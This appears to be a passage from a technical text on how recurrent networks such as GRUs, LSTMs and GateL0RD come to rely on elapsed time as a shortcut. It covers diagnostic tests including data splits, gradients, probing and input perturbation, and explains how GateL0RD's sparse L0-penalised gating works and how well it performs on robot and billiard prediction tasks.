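If a model that knows only the time scores well, time predicts the label in these data. That link may be genuine, as with seasonal diseases, and a network with better inputs may not use it. A low score doesn't rule out a problem. In the robot recordings, the agent is about as likely to move one way as the other at any step, so a model that knew only the step number could do little better than predict no movement. The GRU and the LSTM still failed when the trend disappeared.

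### Splitting the data by recording period

Splitting the data by recording period requires training the network again. If accuracy is high when neighbouring moments are split between the training and test sets, but much lower on whole periods left out of training, the network has probably learned to recognise the period.

*The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in three sets of EEG recordings from 74 people doing memory tasks. Four non-recurrent classifiers had to tell an easier task from a harder one. The classifier most prone to overfitting was right 85.2% of the time with shuffled splits, but 65.9% of the time when it trained on the first period and classified later ones. The simplest classifier's accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 59.4%.

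The strict split also left less training data, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the first classifier still reached only 69.8% when trained on two periods instead of one. The score could also drop if a genuine signal changes between periods, for example because the electrodes shift.

Leaving out whole periods doesn't help if all the periods of one class are next to each other. One of the data sets was arranged this way within each day, and accuracy on a single day was about 10 points higher than across three days, even with the strict splits.

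Splitting by recording exposes a clock only if it works within one recording and fails in others. It would reveal nothing about the growing pushes, because their trend restarts the same way in every recording.

### Looking at the errors

A network's errors can suggest that it relies on elapsed time, and checking them requires no further training. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* reproduces the errors of a decoder that identified letters from EEG. The earlier experimenters had recorded all the samples of each letter together. The decoder mostly confused letters adjacent in the alphabet, such as f and g, not just those with similar pen strokes. With 26 letters, random errors would fall on an adjacent letter only 7.7% of the time.

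We would expect this if the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order and the decoder recognised the time of recording. But the order is partly an assumption, because the main text treats the confused letters as neighbours in time, while the appendix describes only what would follow if the recording was sequential. Some adjacent letters, such as m and n, also look alike, so similar strokes could explain some of the confusions. Recording the letters in random order would distinguish these explanations, because confusions caused by similar strokes would remain.

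*CrossPT-EEG* (2024) found a similar sign in recordings that grouped pictures by category. Accuracy was highest for the first few test pictures, which came soonest after the training data. Growing tiredness could also produce this pattern.

### What gradients can detect

Gradients measure how strongly a trained network's error depends on each part of the input. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, used them to look for shortcuts. For each class c and time step t, they average the gradient of the loss L over the n_c training examples in that class, and take the absolute value:

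δ_{t,c} = | (1/n_c) Σ_{i in c} ∂L/∂x_{i,t} |

The class's score is the largest of these values as a share of their sum:

SAG(c) = max_t δ_{t,c} / Σ_t δ_{t,c}

A score above 0.15 counts as evidence of a shortcut. To test the method, Ibarra and colleagues added a spike to the first point of every training example in one class of 40 two-class data sets. They used a ResNet18, which is convolutional, not recurrent. The spike clearly harmed the network in 24 data sets. In one, accuracy on test data without the spike fell from 90% to 49%.

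The method flagged the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 data sets, and it flagged nothing when the training data had no spike. But the margin was narrow, since the highest score without a spike was 0.146. In four of the data sets with a spike, the method also flagged the unaltered class.

The score is designed to detect shortcuts at single time points. If a network depended equally on all fifty steps of a robot recording, the score would be 1/50, or 0.02. If its dependence grew in proportion to the step number, the score would be 50/1275, or about 0.04. Both scores would be far below the threshold. Gradients of opposite sign cancel in the average, which could hide effects that go in both directions. A high score may also not indicate a shortcut if the classes really do differ at one moment.

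Changing the input is therefore a useful follow-up. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), people imagined moving their left or right hand when an arrow appeared. Maps of what influenced the deep networks highlighted the brain's early response, most likely to the arrow itself. Starting the input half a second later, to exclude this response, reduced the deep networks' accuracy but hardly affected a standard method that ignores timing within the input.

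### Changing when things happen

Testing the same network on altered recordings gives more direct evidence than checking the training data for spurious links, because a network won't necessarily use them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) examined classifiers trained on sounds that came with a misleading background. Without the background, the classifiers did worse on four pairings, such as birds with wind, but there was no sign of a shortcut for dogs with clocks.

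We can test whether a network relies on elapsed time by changing when an event happens, as Gumbsch and colleagues did with the gripper's grasp. We can then check when the network predicts that the box will start moving. If it relies on elapsed time, it should predict movement soon after step 5, even when the grasp comes at step 9. If the longer approach merely confuses it, its mistaken predictions should be no more common then than at other times. We can't distinguish these cases from the average errors that Gumbsch and colleagues report.

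Another option is to insert idle steps at the start. The first pushes in the robot's training recordings are almost zero, so a few steps without any push should resemble the training data. They change the step count but not the positions. If the errors grow with the number of idle steps, the network probably relies on the step count. If they don't, it may still be estimating elapsed time from the strength of the pushes.

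In *ChronoState* (2026), a language model receives the elapsed time as a separate number and needs it to choose an action. Replacing this number with one from another example cut accuracy from 92–94% to 32–34%. When the choices included the action that suited the false time, the model picked it in about 90% of cases. The errors therefore followed the false time, whereas they would have been more random if the swap had merely disrupted the model.

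### Shuffling the strength of the pushes

The robot study lacks a control that separates strong pushes from the loss of their link with time. It would be easy to add. The control would keep the fifty factors that scale the training pushes, but put them in a new random order for each recording:

a_t = f_{π(t)} · u_t

Here u_t is the full-sized random push, f_1 to f_50 are the original factors, and π is a random reordering of the steps. Every recording has the same mix of weak and strong pushes as in training, but the step number no longer indicates how strong a push will be.

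Testing the existing networks on these recordings would need no training. A second experiment would train new networks on the shuffled pushes and test them on full-sized ones. Training one GateL0RD network on this task took Gumbsch and colleagues only three to four hours. The two results are most informative together:

| Trained on growing pushes, tested on shuffled ones | Trained on shuffled pushes, tested on full-sized ones | Likely explanation of the original failure |
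|---|---|---|
| High error | Low error | Losing the trend |
| Low error | High error | Long runs of strong pushes |
| High error | High error | Both |
| Low error | Low error | Neither alone, but the two in combination |

Shuffling also makes the agent move further early. By the same rough estimate, its mean squared distance from the start is 28 times as large at step 10 as with growing pushes, and equal at step 50. Averaged over all steps, it is about twice as large as with growing pushes, compared with six times for full-sized pushes. If the LSTM's error only doubled, to about 0.0004, the extra distance could explain that increase. An error near 0.017 would reproduce the whole failure. The agent would also tend to gain control of the robot earlier, so the fairest comparison is between recordings in which control begins at the same step, or never begins.

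A network could also have a high error on shuffled pushes because it relied on how smoothly the pushes grow in training, where each tends to be about as strong as the last. You can check this by starting each recording at a random point in the rising sequence of factors and returning to the weakest after the strongest. The factors then still rise smoothly, apart from one drop, but they don't indicate the time since the start. If the network does well on these recordings but not on the shuffled ones, it probably relied on smooth growth. If it fails on both, elapsed time is the more likely explanation.

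### Finding time in the hidden state, and removing it

The most laborious test begins with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the step number from the hidden state. Accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the network relies on elapsed time, because a hidden state that keeps changing usually contains some information about the time, whether or not the output depends on it. Repeating the probe on an untrained network shows how much of this information arises without learning.

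Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in other sentences 78–83% of the time, about as often as with LSTMs trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors.

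We can find out whether a network uses some information by removing it and seeing whether the predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a probe to detect the information, delete the directions the probe relies on, and repeat until no probe beats guessing. They tried this on BERT, a language model that isn't recurrent. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information left BERT's word predictions 94% accurate, as before. Deleting the part of speech reduced their accuracy to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%.

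The comparison with random directions is essential. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the procedure for grammatical relations. The procedure deleted 779 directions and left 9% accuracy, but deleting 779 random directions left 5%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used the relations. Two more precise methods deleted only 41 directions each and left 79% and 87% accuracy, compared with 94% after random deletions. These results suggest that BERT used the grammatical relations.

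The robot networks have only eight numbers in their hidden state, so deleting even a few directions could ruin them. It would be safest to treat the step number as a single quantity and delete only one direction, repeating the deletion at every step so that the network can't rebuild it. A direction found in the training recordings would also reflect the strength of recent pushes, so it is better to use the shuffled recordings, where strength and time are unrelated.

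If the network uses elapsed time as a shortcut, deleting it should raise the error on the test set and lower it on the generalisation set. If neither error changes, the network probably doesn't use time in that form, though it could still use a copy that a linear probe can't detect. If both errors rise, the deletion may have removed something the task needs.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts deletion with transplanting information from one run of a network into another, which tests whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) used a transplant on a recurrent network that had learned to navigate. Starting the network with a hidden state it normally reached later cut its typical search from about 250 steps to 50. Randomising the part of the state most closely related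 to the task undid the gain, while randomising the unrelated part made no difference. With the robot, one could transplant the time signal from step 45 into step 5 and see whether the network predicts that the robot will move before the agent has reached the computer.

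## How does a gate that keeps the hidden state still work?

If the trouble comes from a hidden state that changes at every step, one remedy is a network whose hidden state mostly stays the same. Gumbsch and colleagues designed GateL0RD (Gated L0 Regularized Dynamics) to do this. They hypothesize that many hidden facts about the physical world stay constant for long periods and change only at particular moments. For example, someone who has put a key in a pocket only needs to remember that it is there. Similarly, an object's shape determines how it falls, and that shape stays the same until the object shatters on the floor. In the robot task, the one hidden fact is whether the agent controls the robot, and it changes at most once in fifty steps.

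A hidden state that stays the same can't record the passing of time. If it is identical at steps 10 and 40, the network gives the same output for the same input at both. To tell k periods apart, the state must change at least k − 1 times. Counting all fifty steps of a robot recording therefore takes 49 changes, whereas remembering that the agent has reached the computer takes one. GateL0RD penalizes every change, so keeping a clock incurs a much larger penalty than remembering rare events.

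The network can still get some information about time. The current push gives a rough estimate of the step number without any memory. When the state does change, its new value can also depend on the inputs at that moment, which differ between early and late steps.

### Counting the changes

The cost at each step is the number of hidden-state entries that differ from the step before, known as the L0 norm of the change:

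‖h_t − h_{t-1}‖_0 = number of entries j with h_t^j ≠ h_{t-1}^j

If the state goes from (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, −0.1), the count is 1. It would also be 1 if the second entry had changed by only 0.0001.

Gradient descent can't minimise this count directly. Reducing a change from 0.1 to 0.09 leaves the count at 1, so the slope is zero. The count falls only when the change disappears. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because eight entries over fifty steps can stay or change in 2^400 patterns.

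In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) faced the same obstacle when removing unnecessary weights from networks. They multiplied each weight by a random gate that could be exactly zero, and penalised the probability that the gate was not zero. This probability changes smoothly as training adjusts the gate, whereas the number of nonzero gates does not. They also chose the L0 norm because, unlike a penalty on the size of the weights, it doesn't shrink the weights that remain.

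Gumbsch and colleagues borrowed the idea of counting open gates but applied it to changes in the hidden state. A gate on a weight is fixed after training, whereas their GateL0RD network sets a gate for each hidden-state entry at every step, based on the input and the previous state.

### One update, step by step

GateL0RD first computes a gate input s_t for each entry. A small network g calculates it from the current input and the old state, and during training the program adds random noise:

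s_t = g(x_t, h_{t-1}) + ε

The noise ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.32. After training, ε is set to 0. The gate itself is

Λ(s) = max(0, tanh(s)).

Gumbsch and colleagues call this function ReTanh. It is exactly zero for every s up to zero, then rises towards 1 without quite reaching it. A second small network r proposes a new value for the entry, and the gate determines how far the entry moves towards it:

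h_t = h_{t-1} + Λ(s_t) · (r(x_t, h_{t-1}) − h_{t-1})

Suppose that an entry has the value 0.5 and the proposal is −0.8. If the gate input is −0.3, tanh(−0.3) is negative, so the gate is 0 and the entry stays at exactly 0.5. If the gate input is 0.2, the gate is tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197 and the new value is

0.5 + 0.197 · (−0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 0.24.

A GRU's sigmoid gate would have been 0.43 for the gate input of −0.3, and would have moved the entry to about −0.05.

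Finally, GateL0RD computes its output from the current input and the new state together:

ŷ_t = p(x_t, h_t) · o(x_t, h_t)

Here p and o are single layers. The outputs of p lie between −1 and 1, and those of o lie between 0 and 1. The push can affect the prediction without passing through the memory. The product also suits the robot task, where the robot's movement is roughly the push multiplied by 1 if the agent has control and by 0 if it doesn't. If one entry of the hidden state records whether the agent has control, o can supply the 1 or 0 and p can supply the push.

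### What the noise does

The noise can open a gate that is only just closed. If g gives −0.3, the gate is closed on average, but the noise lifts its input above zero 17% of the time. The table shows the effect over a whole recording if g gives the same value at every step.

| Value of g | Chance of opening at one step in training | Chance of staying closed for fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 17% | 0.008% |
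| −0.6 | 2.9% | 23% |
| −1.0 | 0.08% | 96% |

Each accidental opening adds to the penalty and overwrites part of the memory. Training can avoid this by moving g well below zero on steps where nothing should change. Likewise, g has to be well above zero for a gate to open reliably.

The noise also lets closed gates reopen. When s is below zero, a small change in s leaves the gate at zero, so the network g gets no gradient from the prediction error or the penalty. If the noise opens the gate, training can adjust g according to whether the opening reduced the error. With 6,400 recordings of fifty steps, a gate for which g always outputs −1 still opens about 250 times per pass through the training data. At −2, it almost never opens.

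Gates can close for good even without a penalty, as Gumbsch and colleagues found when they trained GateL0RD to predict the path of a billiard ball. With the penalty switched off, each gate was open less than half of the time after 5,000 passes, and on average fewer than six of the eight hidden-state entries changed during a recording. With a strong penalty, about two entries changed. They compare gates that stay closed to rectified units that get stuck at zero and stop learning, but they consider the closing an advantage whenever a stable state is useful.

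### What an opening costs

The complete loss adds the prediction error and the cost of the open gates at every step:

loss = Σ_t [ prediction error at step t + λ · (number of open gates at step t) ]

The weight λ was 0.001 in the robot task, 0.0001 in the grasping task and 0.01 when Gumbsch and colleagues used GateL0RD for reinforcement learning. Strictly, the loss counts open gates rather than changed entries, but the two counts differ only if a proposed value exactly equals the old one.

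After training, GateL0RD's average squared error in the robot task was 0.00015 per step on the test set, or 0.0075 over a whole recording. If the loss sums the errors over steps as written, each gate opening adds 0.001 to it, as much as the prediction error of almost seven steps. An opening therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the total error by more than 0.001.

Recording that the agent has gained control easily passes this test. Suppose that the network misses this and predicts that the robot is standing still when it has moved 0.2 in each direction. The squared error at that single step, averaged over the four coordinates, is

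(0.2² + 0.2²)/4 = 0.02,

which is 20 times the cost of the opening. The error then continues at later steps.

A clock that changes at every step would add a penalty of 0.049 per recording. GateL0RD's total error without such a clock is only 0.0075, so even removing all of that error wouldn't offset the penalty. A cruder clock could still be worthwhile. A single change halfway through would distinguish early steps from late ones and add a penalty of 0.001, which would be offset if the change reduced the total error by more than about 13%.

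### Training through a step function

The number of open gates has the same problem as the original count, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Gumbsch and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator. When the network runs forwards, a closed gate counts as 0 and an open gate as 1. When training works backwards from the loss to the weights, it treats this step function as a straight line with slope 1.

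The effect on a gate is easy to work out. With Θ for the step function, the chain rule gives

slope of λΘ(Λ(s)) ≈ λ · 1 · Λ′(s) = λ(1 − tanh²(s)) if s > 0, and 0 if s < 0.

At s = 0.2, this is 0.00096, and at s = 2 it is 0.00007. The penalty therefore pushes an open gate towards closing, about 14 times as strongly when the gate has only just opened as when it is almost fully open.

This is also the slope of λΛ(s), a penalty on how far the gate opens. The loss counts openings regardless of size, but the network is trained with the gradient of an L1 penalty on the gate, so the name "L0 penalty" is somewhat misleading about training. GateL0RD still differs from a network with an ordinary L1 penalty and sigmoid gates, because its gates can reach zero and stay there.

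*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) names the straight-through estimator and credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It points out that the estimator is biased, and that its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer of on/off units. *MuProp* (2015) describes the estimator as simple and effective in practice, but reports that an unbiased method did significantly better on some tasks. The term is also ambiguous. GateL0RD uses the crude version, which substitutes a constant slope. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this version from an estimator derived from a probability model of random on/off units.

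The estimator's bias should do less harm in GateL0RD than in networks with on/off gates, because only the penalty's gradient uses the estimator. The gradient of the prediction error uses the ordinary derivative of tanh, so it is exact for each sample of noise.

Gumbsch and colleagues could also have penalised the probability that the gate opens, as Louizos and colleagues did. With Gaussian noise, this probability has a known formula and a smooth slope. If g is −0.3, the slope is 0.80λ, while the straight-through estimate is about 0.16λ on average because it is zero when the gate stays closed. Both push the gate in the same direction, but the straight-through estimator pushes more weakly on gates that are nearly always closed.

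### Why the penalty can't simply be added to a GRU or LSTM

A sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, so if someone added the L0 penalty to a GRU with eight hidden-state entries, all eight would count as changed at each of the fifty steps. The penalty would be 0.4 for every recording, whatever the weights, so training could not reduce it.

Replacing the sigmoid with ReTanh would let a GRU's state stay constant. But a GRU's output is its state, so its predictions would then stop responding to the pushes.

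An LSTM's cell stays the same only if the gate on the old value is exactly 1 and the gate on the new one is exactly 0. ReTanh can reach 0 but not 1, so an LSTM that used it for both gates could block new information but would still slowly lose the old. GateL0RD avoids this by using one gate for both purposes, as a GRU does, so that closing it blocks the new value and keeps all of the old one. It separates the memory from the output, as an LSTM does, and has about as many weights as a GRU.

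### Which parts of the design matter

Gumbsch and colleagues tested several parts of GateL0RD by changing or removing them. They used the billiard ball to compare gates, noise levels and starting states, and robot recordings to compare output functions. The pushes in those recordings were full-sized throughout instead of growing, so the results measure general accuracy rather than reliance on elapsed time.

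Gumbsch and colleagues compared ReTanh as the gate function with a sigmoid and with a step function that either keeps the old value or replaces it completely. ReTanh was about as accurate as the sigmoid, so the ability to close completely did not noticeably reduce accuracy here. The step function did worse, and without the penalty its error rose during training. They think the network benefits from being able to mix old and new values. But with the step function, the prediction error also has to be backpropagated through the straight-through estimator, so poorer gradients could be another reason.

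On/off gates can also do better than sigmoid gates. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling*, gave each entry of a GRU's state an extra gate that is either 0 or 1, and trained it with a similar estimator. On five tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 4,000 steps, the network averaged 71.6% accuracy, compared with 59.4% when the extra gates were sigmoids. These sequences are much longer than the billiard recordings, which had only fifty steps. Over thousands of steps, even a small leak destroys most of a memory, so holding it exactly may matter more than being able to mix old and new values.

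Gumbsch and colleagues tried no noise and noise with variances of 0.01 and 0.1, with λ at 0.01. Accuracy did not change noticeably, but the gates opened less often with more noise, as one would expect if training keeps them further from the threshold.

The starting state made a larger difference. Starting from zero instead of a state based on the first inputs harmed the LSTM and GateL0RD much more than the GRU. GateL0RD has a particular reason to benefit from a good starting state, because the penalty counts only later changes and the network can store information at the start without penalty. The ball's first two positions give its velocity, which stays nearly the same until the ball hits something.

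The product in the output also mattered. When Gumbsch and colleagues removed o and kept only p, GateL0RD's error in the robot task was much higher. They suggest that the lack of such a product may also explain why the Elman network did worse in most of their tasks. The output function therefore also differs between GateL0RD and the other networks, and could affect their comparison even if the sparse updates made no difference.

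### Earlier networks that update on a schedule

Recurrent networks that leave part of their state unchanged existed well before GateL0RD. In the simplest ones, such as the Clockwork RNN, the step number determines when an entry can change.

*A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014) includes a test of how well such a network keeps time. The networks received no input and had to reproduce a snippet of music, 320 numbers long. Without input, a network can only produce the right number at each step from how its state has developed since the start. The largest Clockwork RNN had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.04 for the LSTM and 0.46 for a simple recurrent network. The correct output in this task depends only on elapsed time, so the schedule is an advantage. The same ability could easily become a weakness when time is irrelevant, as in the robot task, where the Clockwork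 RNN had the largest error once the trend was gone.

Neil, Pfeiffer and Liu (2016), in *Phased LSTM*, made the schedule learnable. Each entry in the hidden state has a gate that opens and closes in a regular cycle, and training adjusts the cycle's length and when it starts. In most of their experiments, the gate was open for only 5% of each cycle. While the gate was closed, the entry stayed the same in the trained network, but during training a tiny leak let gradients pass. The network can hold a memory for a long time, but the content of the input doesn't affect when the gate opens.

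The network that Yin and colleagues proposed in 2026 also follows a schedule by default. A sum of sine waves in the step number t determines whether each gate is open:

gate_i = 1 if b_i + Σ_k α_ik sin(ω_k t + φ_ik) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Training sets the amplitudes, phases and offsets in the gate formula, but the input doesn't appear in it. The gates depend on elapsed time, so the hidden state can stay unchanged for long periods. Yin and colleagues note that a network that reads the data could control the gates instead. With the default schedule, an entry that was closed when the agent reached the computer could not record the event at that step.

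### Earlier networks that learn when to update

*Skip RNN* (Campos, Jou and colleagues, 2017) used one on/off gate for the whole hidden state and added a penalty for each update. Its loss is close to GateL0RD's, but the gate works like a timer. After an update, the network computes an increment from its new state. It adds this increment to a running total at each step and updates again when the total reaches 0.5. With an increment of 0.1, it skips four steps and updates at the fifth.

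The increment depends only on the hidden state, which doesn't change during the skipped steps, so the network fixes the length of the gap before it begins. No input can end it early. If the agent reached the computer during the gap, a Skip RNN could not respond until the gap was over.

In one test by Campos and colleagues, networks had to read 50 numbers and add the two that were marked. Skip RNNs solved it with about half the usual number of updates, whereas a GRU that skipped just 2% of its updates at random failed. The researchers take this as evidence that the network learns which inputs matter, and it did mostly stop updating once it had found the second marker. But the first marker was always among the first five numbers and the second among the last 25, and the networks learned to skip most of the 20 numbers in between, where no marker ever appeared.

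Skipping most of steps 6 to 25 saves computation on these data, but the rule is to add the marked numbers wherever they are, and a network that skips those steps would probably miss a marker at step 15. A penalty on updates can therefore encourage a shortcut based on elapsed time if the network can time its updates and the important events always come at similar times.

Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, kept the LSTM's usual gates but trained them to be nearly open or nearly closed. They had found that most input and forget gate values were around 0.5 in an ordinary LSTM trained to translate German into English. During training, they added noise inside the sigmoid, which makes intermediate values unreliable, much as the noise in GateL0RD does. On a standard test of next-word prediction, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain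 the predictions are, from 57.3 to 56.1. The gates still never reach exactly 0 or 1, and the network has no penalty for updating.

The closest relative of GateL0RD is the selective-activation network of Hartvigsen, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Selectively Update State Neurons in Recurrent Networks*. A small additional network reads the current input and the previous state, then decides separately for each entry whether to update it or copy the old value. The loss includes a cost for the probability of updating. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared this design with several of the others on EEG recordings, half of which contained epileptic seizures:

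| Network | What determines the updates | Updates skipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | nothing, always updates | 0% | 84.7% |
| Clockwork RNN | fixed schedule | 81% | 67.1% |
| Phased LSTM | learned schedule | 69% | 81.4% |
| Skip RNN | timer set at the last update | 82% | 58.4% |
| Selective-activation network | current input and state | 76% | 81.6% |
| Random updates | chance | 76% | 51.1% |

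The selective-activation network skipped about three quarters of its updates and was only three percentage points less accurate than the GRU. The Phased LSTM was just as accurate with a schedule that ignored the input, though it skipped somewhat fewer updates. Good accuracy therefore doesn't always require the timing of updates to depend on the input. But these networks only classified short recordings, which Hartvigsen and colleagues had reduced to 17 steps, and the output never had to change at a particular moment in response to an event.

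Hartvigsen and colleagues built their network on a GRU, so its output stays constant whenever its hidden state does. This is harmless when the network gives one answer at the end, but not when it has to predict a different movement at every step. According to Gumbsch and colleagues, earlier networks with on/off gates were designed for classification or language, and nobody had applied them to prediction or control under partial observability. GateL0RD's main additions are a gate that can close completely or open partway, and an output that can change with the input while the memory stays the same. The larger system in *Developing hierarchical anticipations* also learns to predict the situations in which GateL0RD's hidden state will change.

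## Is it the sparsity that helps, and where does it not?

GateL0RD differs from an LSTM in its gates, its penalty, the noise added to its gates in training and its output function. Any of these could explain its much lower error on the robot's generalisation set. Gumbsch and colleagues credit the sparse updates. Their best evidence is a comparison with two networks that keep GateL0RD's output function but let the hidden state change a little at every step.

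### Penalising the size of each change

The two variants have sigmoid gates, one with an L1 penalty proportional to how far each gate opens and the other with an L2 penalty that falls mainly on gates that open wide. Gumbsch and colleagues trained both on recordings with growing pushes, with the same penalty weight as GateL0RD (λ = 0.001).

On the test set, both variants made smaller errors than GateL0RD, and the L2 variant had the lowest average error of any network in the study. On the generalisation set, both variants' errors rose sharply, much like those of the GRU and the LSTM.

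Like GateL0RD, both variants pass the current push directly to the output, but they still failed once the trend was gone. Direct access to the input is therefore not enough to prevent the failure, unless the L1 and L2 penalties themselves hurt performance.

That is possible because these penalties are small for slow drift. An entry whose gate stays at 0.01 makes a good clock over fifty steps. The table compares the penalty for such a clock with the penalty for opening one gate once, to 0.9, to record that the agent has gained control. The L2 penalty in the table is a sum of squares.

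| Penalty | One gate opens once, to 0.9 | One gate stays at 0.01 for fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| L1 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| L2 | 0.0008 | 0.000005 |

The clock incurs a smaller L1 or L2 penalty than the one memory the task requires, but its L0 penalty is fifty times as large as the memory's.

But training follows the slope of a penalty, not its value, and the straight-through estimator gives GateL0RD's penalty the same slope as an L1 penalty on its gates. So in training, the L1 variant differs from GateL0RD mainly in the shape of the gate. When a gate is at 0.01, the slope with respect to the gate's input is about λ for GateL0RD and 0.0099λ for the sigmoid. The penalty therefore pushes GateL0RD's gate about 100 times as hard, and a small drop in the input closes that gate completely. The noise typically shifts the inputs of GateL0RD's gates by about 0.3, which also keeps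 the gates from staying near 0.01 during training. Gumbsch and colleagues do not mention whether the sigmoid variants had the same noise.

The gate's ability to close probably matters, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the strength of the penalty. The same λ puts much less pressure on a nearly closed sigmoid gate, so a larger λ might have made the L1 variant more robust.

The experiment also does not show whether GateL0RD needs any penalty. A direct test would be to set λ to 0, keep the gates that can close, and measure the error on the robot's generalisation set, but Gumbsch and colleagues do not report this result. They believe that GateL0RD without the penalty would still generalise to new data better than a GRU or an LSTM, because many of its gates close during training anyway. Their evidence for this comes from the billiard ball experiment, where no input tracked elapsed time.

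### When the gates opened

If GateL0RD stores only information missing from its inputs, its gates should open when the agent gains control of the robot and stay closed otherwise. Gumbsch and colleagues checked this on the recordings without a trend. At least one gate opened at 97.8% of the steps where the agent gained control and at 8.9% of all other steps.

This clear difference shows that the gates still responded to the right event when the pushes were stronger than in training. But control begins at most once in fifty steps, and in only half of the recordings. The 8.9% amounts to about 4.4 steps with an open gate per recording, compared with an average of 0.5 for the start of control. So at roughly nine out of ten steps with an open gate, control did not begin.

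Many of these openings may be harmless. The network could spread one update over several steps, or open a gate slightly when the agent passes close to the computer. A gate at 0.01 also counts the same as one at 0.9. But four changes are enough to divide a recording into five periods, so the hidden state could still roughly track elapsed time. Gumbsch and colleagues do not report how the extra openings were distributed over the fifty steps. They would be no cause for concern if they clustered around the start of control, but if they tended to come at the same steps in every recording, that would suggest the network still relied somewhat on elapsed time, which could partly explain why GateL0RD's own error rose sevenfold.

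### Predicting a billiard ball from one's own predictions

The billiard experiment tests a different change between training and use. The networks' only input was the position of a ball on a table with little friction. After two true positions, they predicted its path over fifty steps, using each prediction as the next input.

Gumbsch and colleagues first trained the networks with teacher forcing, which gives the network the true position at every step instead of its own prediction. This makes learning easier, but the network never trains on its own slightly wrong predictions. After this training, only GateL0RD with the penalty predicted the path reasonably well. The other networks seemed to have learned to re-estimate the ball's velocity at every step, which works only while the positions are accurate.

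A simple case shows why this is costly. Suppose that the ball moves in a straight line and that each prediction adds a fresh error with standard deviation σ. If the network recalculates the velocity from its last two predictions, every error also enters the velocity and is repeated at each later step. After fifty predictions, the standard deviation of the error in position is

σ √(1² + 2² + … + 50²) ≈ 207σ.

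If the network instead fixes the velocity at the start, with an error of size σ, and keeps adding it to the last position, the result is

σ √(50² + 50) ≈ 50σ.

The penalty favours the second method, since the velocity needs updating only when the ball hits something.

Scheduled sampling is the usual remedy. As in the robot experiment, the network's own predictions gradually replaced the true positions as its inputs. At pass i through the training data, the probability of receiving a true position was 0.998^i, which falls to a half after about 350 passes. All the networks did better with this training, and GateL0RD still had the lowest average error, though every network could now make usable predictions.

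With teacher forcing, GateL0RD had a lower average error than the other networks even when λ was 0. Part of its advantage in this task therefore probably comes from its gates or its output function, and the rest from the penalty. This is the closest the study comes to separating these effects on data that differ from the training data, but the data differ in the source of the positions rather than in any link with time.

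With scheduled sampling, the penalty made little difference to accuracy for λ from 0 to 0.01, although the gates opened less often as λ increased. The error was lowest at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.1 the predictions got worse, and on average fewer than two entries of the hidden state changed during a recording. The ball's velocity has two components, so the network presumably could not keep both up to date.

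The plotted examples also show a limit to what the penalty prevents. With λ = 0.01, the network changed the same two entries at each collision, apparently one for each component of the velocity. With λ = 0.001, it changed a different entry at each collision, so its state could also show how many collisions had occurred. The penalty discourages counting steps, but a network that already updates its state at an event can count events without increasing the penalty. If the events came at regular intervals in training, that count would also measure elapsed time.

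### Tasks that suit a constant state, and tasks that don't

GateL0RD did especially well when the network had to remember one fixed quantity for a long time. In the Shepherd task, a sheep walks straight down behind a wall, and an agent has to place a cage where the sheep will come out. The network must remember the sheep's horizontal position for more than thirty steps, long enough for a sigmoid gate at 0.01 to replace 26% of a stored value. The GRU and the Elman network hardly learned to predict where the sheep would reappear. The LSTM improved slowly and did not reliably match GateL0RD's accuracy. When Gumbsch and colleagues used the networks for planning, only the agent with GateL0RD caught the sheep more than half the time.

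GateL0RD also replaced the LSTM in a reinforcement learning program for small grid worlds, where an agent must, for example, remember that it has picked up a key. GateL0RD learned faster and succeeded at least as often in every task. When the agents from two of the tasks moved to larger grids, where they had to remember things for longer, those with GateL0RD again did better. These experiments support the idea that a closed gate preserves a memory, but they don't test whether the network ignores elapsed time.

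The advantage disappeared on a more varied set of recordings from the simulated robot arm, in which the arm pushed, slid or flicked the box as well as lifting it. After training on 12,800 recordings of fifty steps, all the networks were about equally accurate. GateL0RD was slightly worse than the others with λ = 0.001 and slightly better with λ = 0. The inputs left out the gripper's speed, which changes continuously, so a network that seldom updates its state has an outdated estimate of it. Gumbsch and colleagues call their penalty on state updates counterproductive when the quantities missing from the inputs keep changing.

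The gripper's speed was also hidden in the experiment with the grasp at the fifth step, and GateL0RD's error rose the least there when the grasp came later. The penalty in that experiment was ten times weaker (λ = 0.0001). A penalty might therefore make a network more robust even if it doesn't improve ordinary accuracy, but the varied recordings can't show this because the test set came from the same source as the training set.

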